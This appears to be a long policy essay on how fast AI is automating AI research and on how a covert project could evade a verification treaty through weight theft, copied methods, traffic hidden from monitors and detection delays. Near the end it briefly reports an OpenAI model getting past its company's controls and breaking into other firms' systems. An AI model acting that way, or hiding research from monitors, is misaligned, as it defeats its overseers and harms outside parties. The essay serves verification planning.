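In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a post by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, reproduces a chart from a later OpenAI report. It shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. This spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much sooner they finish their work.

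### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten days. AI can do eight days' worth of it, such as writing code and setting up experiments, and people need the other two to decide what to try and to check the results. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes two days, so research goes at most five times as fast. If AI only halves the time its part takes, the project takes six days and goes about 1.7 times as fast.

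Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

The same arithmetic, applied to the index, would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times if the tasks that Claude led in August had once filled 26% of the researchers' time and now took none. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from other sources, such as the tasks on which Claude collaborates. Doing 90% of the work in half the time would give a speed-up of 1.8 times.

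The speedup limit also rises slowly at first and steeply near full automation. Going from 26% to 52% of the work automated raises it from 1.35 to 2.1, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20. An index of automation can therefore climb for a long time before research gets much faster.

AI is also likely to take over the easy tasks first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest. The robot might pick 90% of the apples, but if those apples accounted for only 30% of a person's total picking time, the harvest goes about 1.4 times as fast.

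Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but it may not. An agent might try fifty versions of an idea overnight when a person would have tried three. If the extra tries lead to better results, research can speed up by more than we would expect from the time saved. Researchers have to measure progress directly to find out whether this happens.

### How much faster research goes

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of Anthropic's figures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusions and an estimate from the system card, Anthropic's safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5.

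| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times | Anthropic, in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | April 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic, in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Speed-up in the Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in Mowshowitz |
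| Pace of capability gains, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | November 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR, in Mowshowitz |

The figures are smaller for measures more closely tied to how fast the models improve, which is what matters here. Lines of code are easy to produce in bulk. Staff may misjudge how much time they save, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study which found that AI made engineers less productive.

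METR's figure is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in the same index. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Around then, the leading companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. AI-driven research can't have been the main cause, because ten months later, in February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were still not clearly above zero, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

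The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without a feedback loop. METR's baseline starts just before this earlier acceleration, so the new doubling is in addition to it.

METR thinks AI doing the research probably caused most of the new acceleration. If it caused a little over half of the extra progress, AI alone made research about 1.5 times as fast, which is close to the minimum in the Opus 5.5 system card. METR also saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

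The redactions make the result hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result is worth taking seriously partly because the METR team that produced it did not expect substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

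Outsiders who watched only public models could have missed the change in pace. Mowshowitz says the released models alone would support the view that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks this view fails once unreleased internal models are included. They raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

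### What agents could not do

Research also requires choosing what to study and recognizing when an approach has failed. Companies say little about how well AI does these things. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention this (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

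One test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented servers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the papers were bad, and the reviewers scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

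The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the researchers had first tried, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol instead ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left.

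The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. The bigger uncertainty is how much these failures matter, since Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving a score that a computer can check, today's agents may already be good enough.

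Other evidence on judgment is more favorable to AI. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project, and the agents in the NeurIPS test failed partly because they kept taking reasonable small steps in a bad direction.

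Even on problems with a score to improve, results have been mixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder reports that the models contributed little. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1% gain takes about $2,500 of human work, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

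### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. In their simplest case, they multiplied three numbers and checked whether the product was above 1.

The return to research is r in the worked model, which sets it to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The estimate of how much better software raises capability comes from Epoch's index, on which doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining number, which is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort.

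They therefore calculate how much each point would have to increase research effort for progress to accelerate. With a return of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. Those points must then at least double research effort again, so each one must raise it by about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had almost no demonstrable benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points. The feedback loop needs 15% per point, which would have produced about a ninefold gain. By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the required strength.

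The true figure may be lower, because staff probably overestimated their gains and because their labor is only one input to research. But the recent figure may be higher, because the calculation averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been increasing and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

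The result is just as sensitive to the return to research. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall below 8%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But if research inputs have also grown much faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding suggests they might have, the threshold would rise again.

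In a July note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. In the same equations, if the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, a company whose staff and chips keep growing would eventually improve its software more than twice as fast as it would with no loop. METR found roughly this speed-up at Anthropic, though the match may be a coincidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the general point that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A research system can also become self-amplifying before anyone can see it speed up.

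### What the numbers say about a covert project

A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips doesn't get this extra push. If the loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, each doubling of the project's software efficiency would take longer than the last, as in the variant of the worked model where r is two-thirds. Its progress could therefore slow down even with the same AI that doubles a growing company's speed. If the loop is above the threshold, progress would accelerate in both.

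A covert project is unlikely to be held back by how many AI agents it can run as researchers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. By Eth and Davidson's estimate, about 3,000 H100s could run that many copies of an early-2025 model. Newer models may need more, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could still run 30,000 agents. A shortage of chips for experiments would be a much bigger constraint.

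The effect of a chip shortage depends on how easily research labor can substitute for experiments. If a covert project had 10% of a leading lab's research staff but only 1% of its chips, and AI multiplied the research labor of both by ten, the lab's research would go 2.4 times as fast and the covert project's only 1.5 times as fast. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing. With an elasticity of 1, both would speed up equally. A speed-up measured at Anthropic is therefore probably the most that a project short of chips could expect from the same models, unless the elasticity is above 1.

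The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found would also hurt a covert project more than a leading lab, because the covert project has few chips to waste on badly designed experiments.

A project limited to small training runs may also face a higher threshold. If pretraining methods improve only 1.5-fold a year at small scale while research inputs grow threefold, the return to research would be about 0.4, and each point of capability would have to add more than 40% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. This calculation is rough because nobody has measured research inputs separately for small-scale work.

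Nearly all of these figures come from companies, whose interests could bias them in either direction. A company that wants governments to coordinate a slowdown, as Anthropic's chief executive does, has a reason to report a fast pace, while one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report a slow one. METR's report is the main independent check on the speed-up, and it covers one company with far more chips than any covert project would have.

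### An experiment that would separate the views

The most useful measurement would be how fast AI agents improve software at several fixed levels of compute, across several generations of model. A company could give the same agents the same research problems with their full compute budget, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it, then repeat the test with each new model.

Comparing budgets would show how much being small slows a covert project. Agents with a tenth of the compute would make progress half as fast if the worked model's main example is right, and a sixth as fast if the AI Futures Project is right.

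Comparing models would show whether research gains compound. If each new model speeds up research at fixed compute by more than the threshold, the loop is accelerating. If the gains stay below it, the skeptics are right for now, even if the company's overall progress has doubled. Strong compounding and a large loss from having few chips would support the AI Futures Project's view.

Randomized experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill want would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a survey. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling compute alone would produce most of the gain from doubling both, inspectors should focus on hidden chips.

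Running the experiment on small training problems like the NanoGPT speedrun would also be cheaper, but it would miss any method that works only at large scale. Even a careful result might soon be out of date, because it would describe the models the company had that month.

Publishing the results could also help a cheater. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's report removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a full account of how to make progress with 1% of the compute would be that kind of information. But governments need only the slowdown factor. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have, and those evaluators could run the comparison and publish only the factor.

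## What a covert project starts with: models, methods and the date of the agreement

A covert project's chips largely determine how fast it moves, but its breakout time also depends on how much of the work others have already done. A project can get its first gain by training a model above the cap, stealing a model, adopting methods that others have found, or using a permitted model for forbidden research. An inspectorate that only counted chips would have a good chance of catching the first but little chance of catching the others.

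### Training a model above the cap

Most verification proposals concentrate on hidden training runs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, and chip inventories, satellite images, power records and whistleblowers could all help detect such runs.

A training run three times over the cap in MIRI's draft treaty may not help a covert project much, because developers have already published the weights of models trained with more compute than that. The run would raise the project's starting growth rate only if it produced a better AI researcher than the project could download. That would take much better methods or a run large enough to occupy 10,000 H100s for months.

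### Stealing a model

A project that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model itself. It has AI researchers as soon as it can load the weights, and it can immediately use its chips for research instead of months of training. In the worked model, the project therefore starts the feedback loop on its first day. It may still not know how the developers trained the model, and it would have to learn or work out their methods to build a better one.

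The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, would publish nearly all AI research but keep model weights secret, because a leak would greatly speed up covert projects. It would cap the data leaving each research site at about a megabyte per second, auction that capacity and copy everything that leaves to a public database. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days using the whole channel and more than three years using 1% of it, and the public could inspect the traffic. The weights also have to travel to the data centers that serve customers, which requires a much faster channel and separate protection.

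Present security falls well short of this. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, though it thought their protection of model weights alone might look better. Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. Network logs and counterintelligence could reveal the theft, but chip inspectors would have little to find, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it.

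### Using other people's methods

A better method immediately lets the same chips do more work. In the worked model's main example, the covert project needs 2.3 years for its first tenfold gain in software efficiency. If researchers working legally publish methods that give the same gain, the project saves those 2.3 years and grows about 40% faster afterward. Inspectors can't detect a hidden team reading a paper. They can only look for the experiments and training runs that follow, and better methods make those smaller.

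The supplement compares research rules by how much of the new methods would leak under each. The AI Futures Project calls its leak estimates very rough and would like security experts to improve on them. The last two columns of the table apply each percentage to every doubling of efficiency, which is one way to read the estimates.

| Rule for legal research | Share of new methods that leaks | Covert project's gain if legal labs improve 10-fold | Covert project's gain if legal labs improve 100-fold |
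|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| Keep research inside secure sites, but let researchers go home and auditors publish redacted reports | 47% | 3.0 times | 8.7 times |
| Keep researchers and auditors on site and allow no communication out | 14% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

A covert project gains less when legal labs publish a 10-fold improvement than when they make a 100-fold improvement under moderate secrecy. This is roughly why the AI Futures Project focuses on preventing new methods instead of hiding them. Only the strictest rule does better, and it requires scientists to live at their data center.

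One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario raised a danger that the table leaves out. New techniques might make models whose weights are already public dangerous, and a project would then need neither theft nor a large training run.

### Putting a permitted model to forbidden work

A legal model on declared chips could also look for better algorithms, which would leave the hidden chips free for testing them. In the worked model's main example, if legal servers supplied nine times as much computing as the hidden cluster, the project would start twice as fast. The gain would be smaller if experiments were the bottleneck, since they would still have to run on the hidden chips.

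Inspectors would have to look at what people ask the models to do. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would allow AI systems to do AI research only inside monitored research sites. Models used for other dangerous work, such as designing chips or studying pandemics, would run elsewhere with their use recorded. Everyday use could go unrecorded, but only on models behind the frontier. These kinds of work can be hard to tell apart, because code for training a fraud detector can look a lot like code for training a language model.

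A commenter on the scenario pointed out that, according to one of the plan's footnotes, a cheat could hide research in the monitored traffic. The commenter added that the plan also depends on models refusing dangerous requests, and that users can often get around these refusals. The plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute, but it has no comparable figures for hidden messages or failed refusals. The commenter thinks that researchers could measure how much hidden traffic a monitored channel can carry, and that nobody is doing so.

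### Publish the research or restrict it?

The AI Futures Project would publish research even though this helps covert projects, because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Without published research, officials who decide which methods to ban would depend on advice from employees of the companies they regulate. A company tempted to cheat inside a declared data center also could not predict what analyses the public would run on its logs.

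Openness would also change what companies want to research. Many researchers think being able to read a model's reasoning is useful for safety. A company that keeps its methods secret may still work on models whose reasoning people can't read, in case a rival does so first. If everyone saw each method immediately, companies would gain much less from developing one first.

A METR employee who supports full openness describes the alternative on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had recently assessed the risks at several AI companies by sending them questions, each of which it had to justify in advance. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. With full openness, outsiders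 could check for themselves. The employee accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead, and so expects governments to settle for a weaker system of outside auditors.

This is a good argument for using openness to police legal laboratories. But openness gives outsiders no view of a hidden laboratory, which would read the others' published work without publishing its own.

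In the comments on the scenario, a reader argued instead that governments should restrict teaching and publishing about advanced learning algorithms, much as the United States has long done with military radar. Researchers would need security clearances, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. To show the drawback of openness, the reader cited Google's decision to publish the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI's dangers and would bring the usual harms of limiting speech. The team was open to restrictions if governments had the will and someone found a way to reduce those harms.

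Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers then discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments, the parties best able to run a covert project, would know about it, and each could use it without the other's knowledge. The reader who wanted restrictions conceded that this would still be very bad news and said the main benefit of restrictions was delay.

The objection is strong. Restricting publication could keep an advance from criminals, small states and rival companies, but the two governments are the most likely to cheat on a deal between them. They could keep each other's officials out of their laboratories, but then neither could check what the other was doing. An advantage of secrecy is that governments can relax it later, as one commenter implied in warning that nobody can reverse full openness.

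Publishing may also slow research less than the AI Futures Project hopes. A commenter who runs a podcast said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had accepted on the show that most of the slowdown in new algorithms would have to come from regulation. If regulation fails to slow them, the team estimates that openness passes about two-thirds of the resulting progress to covert projects.

### Why the date of the agreement matters

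Once AI can do research, hidden chips can supply researchers as well as run the experiments that people design. Suppose a covert project has 10,000 H100s and 50 human researchers, while a leading lab with 1,000 researchers is tripling its software efficiency every year. With the worked model's main values (λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15), the 50 people would improve their software 2.3-fold in two years and about tenfold in six. If the best available model could do all the research from the first day, the same chips would give a 6.7-fold gain in two years and 9,300-fold in six.

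The real difference would be smaller, because even a project that started today would have a lot of help from AI. Both calculations also leave out the shortage of chips for experiments.

A member of the AI Futures Project team told a reader that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began at the automated coder or later. The scenario's deal begins about a year before that point, which the team member thinks looks very good for controlling covert projects, and an earlier start would be better still. The team's estimate implies a 14-fold slowdown for a covert project, which helps explain why the date matters. Each month of the labs' progress that the project can copy saves it about 14 months, so if the labs race for another six months before the deal, the project needs seven years instead of 14.

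This assumes that the cheat can copy everything the leaders have. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, and just closing that gap would take a covert project about eight years at the same slowdown. But an agreement might close the gap legally. Under the plan, other companies and countries are meant to catch up with the frontier, and one reader doubted that China would sign a deal that kept it a year behind. A covert project's starting point could therefore improve for years after the signing, even if the frontier did not move.

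The automated coder is not a sharp boundary, however. In the AI Futures Project's model, automating code lets a project run experiments faster, but further coding improvements matter less as chips for experiments run short. A hidden project would run short early. It would gain more from a model with the research taste to choose good experiments. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked. If it also does so in open-ended research, a deal signed shortly before the automated coder arrives might already be late.

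The same team member thinks a deal becomes more feasible for governments as AI has larger effects on the world, but that waiting for those effects risks acting too late.

### When the automated coder might arrive

The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its members have published several forecasts since the end of 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, and the August update moved them slightly earlier again.

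| Forecast for the automated coder | Published | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland's median | December 2025 | Mid-2032, with a 10% chance of 2085 or later |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's median | April 2026 | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| If progress continues at 75% of the pace in the group's scenario *AI 2027* | August 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| If progress continues at 60% of that pace | August 2026 | Early 2028 |
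| Brendan Halstead's estimate | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Lifland's forecast is the slowest in the table, and by April he had shortened it about as much as Kokotajlo had shortened his. In a simpler model from METR, which is outside the group, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032, a more demanding milestone than automating the coding.

A simple calculation in the August update depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to programming 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. He treats a speed-up of 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today. From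 that starting point, the growth takes nearly nine doublings and leads to the spring of 2030. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

In a late-July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said his median date for full automation of AI research, not just coding, was the end of 2028. By that forecast, the scenario's 2029 deal would come too late. Halstead's estimate implies at least a 60% chance that a deal in January 2029 would begin less than a year before the automated coder arrives, or after it.

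To keep the plan's one-year margin on Kokotajlo's April forecast, a working agreement would have to be in place by about mid-2027. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits what anyone may train or gives inspectors anything to verify. The scenario puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

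Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, an American slowdown could start before the talks produce a treaty, and it would leave a later covert project with less to copy.

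## What detection delay costs and what early warning is worth

An agreement signed early leaves a covert project less to copy, but it still fails if inspectors find the project with too little breakout time left. If automated research compounds, less time is left than the project's early progress suggests.

### How much time discovery leaves

In the worked model's main example (λ = 0.3, β = 0.15, 1% of the leader's compute), the covert project's first tenfold gain in software efficiency takes about 2.3 years, the second 1.7 years and the third 1.2 years. Without the feedback loop, each would take 2.8 years.

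The table shows how much time remains before breakout, defined as a 1,000-fold gain, when others discover the project. The last column is for a violator with as much compute as the leading project. Such a violator would probably be a member of the agreement misusing its declared data centers, and it would go through every stage about four times as fast.

| Software gain at discovery | Covert project, with the loop | Covert project, without the loop | Full-compute violator, with the loop |
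|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5.2 years | 8.3 years | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | Under 4 months |

The harm from delay is easier to see as the time the other side needs to catch up. Suppose it has to match the project's gains with human researchers who triple software efficiency every year. Because the loop compounds the project's gains, a month of delay adds more catch-up time the later it falls. It adds about three weeks at the start of the violation, two months after five years, and three months after six. Without the loop, a month of delay would always add three weeks.

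The conclusion reverses if r is below 1. With β at 0.45, successive tenfold gains take 3.3, 4.7 and 6.6 years, and a month of delay after a 100-fold gain adds less than two weeks to the time needed to catch up. An inspectorate that doesn't know r should plan for the worse case, but it shouldn't assume every late discovery is a disaster.

Governments also have to decide whether to put effort into finding violations or into responding faster. Suppose again that inspectors have a constant 20% chance each year of finding a project, and that governments need a year to respond. They would stop the covert project before breakout 61% of the time. Cutting the response time to three months raises this to 67%, while raising the yearly chance of detection to 30% instead raises it to 78%. Governments would stop a full-compute violator only 7% of the time under the starting assumptions, 10% with better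 detection and 21% with the faster response. Better detection therefore helps more against small hidden projects, and faster response helps more against large declared ones, though nobody knows the real detection rates for either.

### Why late signals are weak

A covert project leaves most of its physical evidence while it is buying chips and fitting out its building, because later software gains do not change the number of chips or the power they draw.

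Inspectors at a declared data center could install power meters. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model and produces large, coordinated peaks, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Operators might be able to disguise one kind of work as the other. Even if they don't, a meter shows only what kind of work the chips are doing, and inspectors can't install one in a data center they haven't found.

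The project may also get better at hiding as its models improve. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that violators could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the verification system. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but a covert project could remove the refusals from its own models.

Late in the project, the remaining signals are people who leave it and the effects of the capability itself, such as a cyberattack that no known model could have carried out. People may leave at any time, but an attack would show that the project already has a usable capability.

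Inspectors who find the building still have to estimate how far the project has progressed. Purchase records and satellite images might date the project's start to within a year. If the project is in its second year, its software gain is between 2.4-fold and 6.7-fold. If it is in its fifth, the gain is between 98-fold and about 650-fold, and the two ends of that range might call for quite different responses.

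### Lines that would trigger an alarm

Several groups have tried to define in advance the point at which automated research should worry governments. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed a red line that would forbid AI systems from improving themselves or each other without explicit human approval and help.

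This red line has a weakness as an early warning of cheating. A state's covert project would have human approval, because officials would have ordered the work and could sign off every step, so it could break the agreement without ever crossing the line. At a declared company, auditors could check who approved what, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval.

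Their own paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and laboratories. It defines two thresholds. AI agents cross the first when they "automate most internal research and engineering", meaning that a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. They cross the second when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

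Clymer and colleagues set the limit for "little compute" at 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is a lot for a covert project. The largest runs of early 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is about 10^28. At 40% of its chips' top speed, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 19 months to reach it, and one with 10,000 would need nearly 80 years. A model could therefore cross the threshold at a leading company and still not give a small covert project a fast breakout.

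The evidence for either threshold comes from the developers, who would track how much code their agents write, the length of tasks those agents can finish, and how much faster employees work with AI in controlled trials. For the higher threshold, Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric, because they think forecasting a jump in capabilities would take many kinds of evidence that are hard to specify in advance. They want companies to tell their home governments quickly about any catastrophic risks that emerge, but in a covert project the home government already knows, because it is the one cheating.

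The Institute for Progress report is broader. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research internationally. The table sorts some of the report's indicators by whether they could expose a hidden project.

| Indicator in Fist and colleagues | Who would have the information | Could it reveal a covert project? |
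|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people | The company | No |
| Gap between a company's internal models and its released ones | The company | No |
| Power readings, or re-running a sample of a data center's jobs | Inspectors at a known site | Only if declared chips are doing some of the forbidden work |
| An AI-made method for breaking a widely used encryption system, or a cheap biological weapon | Whoever sees the result | Perhaps, but only once the capability exists |
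| Intelligence on foreign regulators, laboratory leaders, IT suppliers and chip firms | Spy agencies | Yes |

Only spying works directly against an undeclared project. Fist and colleagues want American agencies to set up a joint team on Chinese technology, with shared access to intercepted communications and human sources, so that analysts can warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. They also recommend that the agencies find ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. The tools for cooperative verification are far behind, and Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

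Even at a declared laboratory, warnings could arrive late or not at all. An OpenAI model recently got past the company's controls and broke into other companies' systems, and neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose this. A bill introduced in June 2026 would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, they can materially speed up AI research.

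Warnings from declared laboratories are still useful for judging covert projects, because they show how fast the same models would work there. If companies found that automated research had doubled in speed, all the times in the worked model would halve, and the covert project would reach its first tenfold gain in 14 months instead of 28. Even if inspectors had found nothing, they would know the search was more urgent and could shorten the interval between their visits to match, much as the IAEA checks the most dangerous materials most often.

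Theft attempts at declared laboratories are another useful signal. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without recruiting a talented team, so an attempt to steal a model that can do research is some evidence that somebody already has the chips to run it. The security measures they recommend would make theft harder and, presumably, easier to notice.

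### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states, rather than depend on inspectors or treaties, deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

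Their escalation ladder starts with espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. On the next rung, a state steals model weights or covertly degrades a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. A state should expect a rival to disable its project if the rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

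All of this requires the rival to know about the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident about that partly because they have very large projects in mind. They argue that satellites could easily spot an American superintelligence compound in the desert. Burying such a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. But *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out hidden clusters of up to 100,000 H100e, which are much smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies, but a secret state project would presumably keep its work off both.

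Knowing that the project exists may not be enough either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a dangerous project nears completion, so rivals have to judge how near it is. In the worked model, the covert project goes from a 100-fold gain to a 1,000-fold gain in 14 months without adding chips, a change that satellites wouldn't detect, though a spy inside the team might.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, and each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. The same secrecy is a problem for deterrence by sabotage. They partly accept this, since they also recommend inspections and AI verifiers that could check a site without revealing its secrets. With those measures, though, the arrangement starts to resemble the treaty they hoped to do without.

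*Plan A* includes a more formal version of the threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. A country that caught the other cheating could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

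In his Forethought essay, Davidson doubts that this would happen fast enough. He thinks violators misusing large declared data centers could finish in a week or so, which would make a few days of delay fatal. They could also keep copying their weights and methods to a safe place as they worked, which would give them a decisive lead in the race to rebuild.

Davidson worries most about whether the other side would act. If the United States cheated, China could keep its data centers and race, or carry out the threat and lose them. Carrying it out would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would end up relatively weaker too, because each country's stored chips would survive. By his figures, the United States would have ten times as many stored chips as China, but less than twice as many in use.

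### Acting on thin evidence

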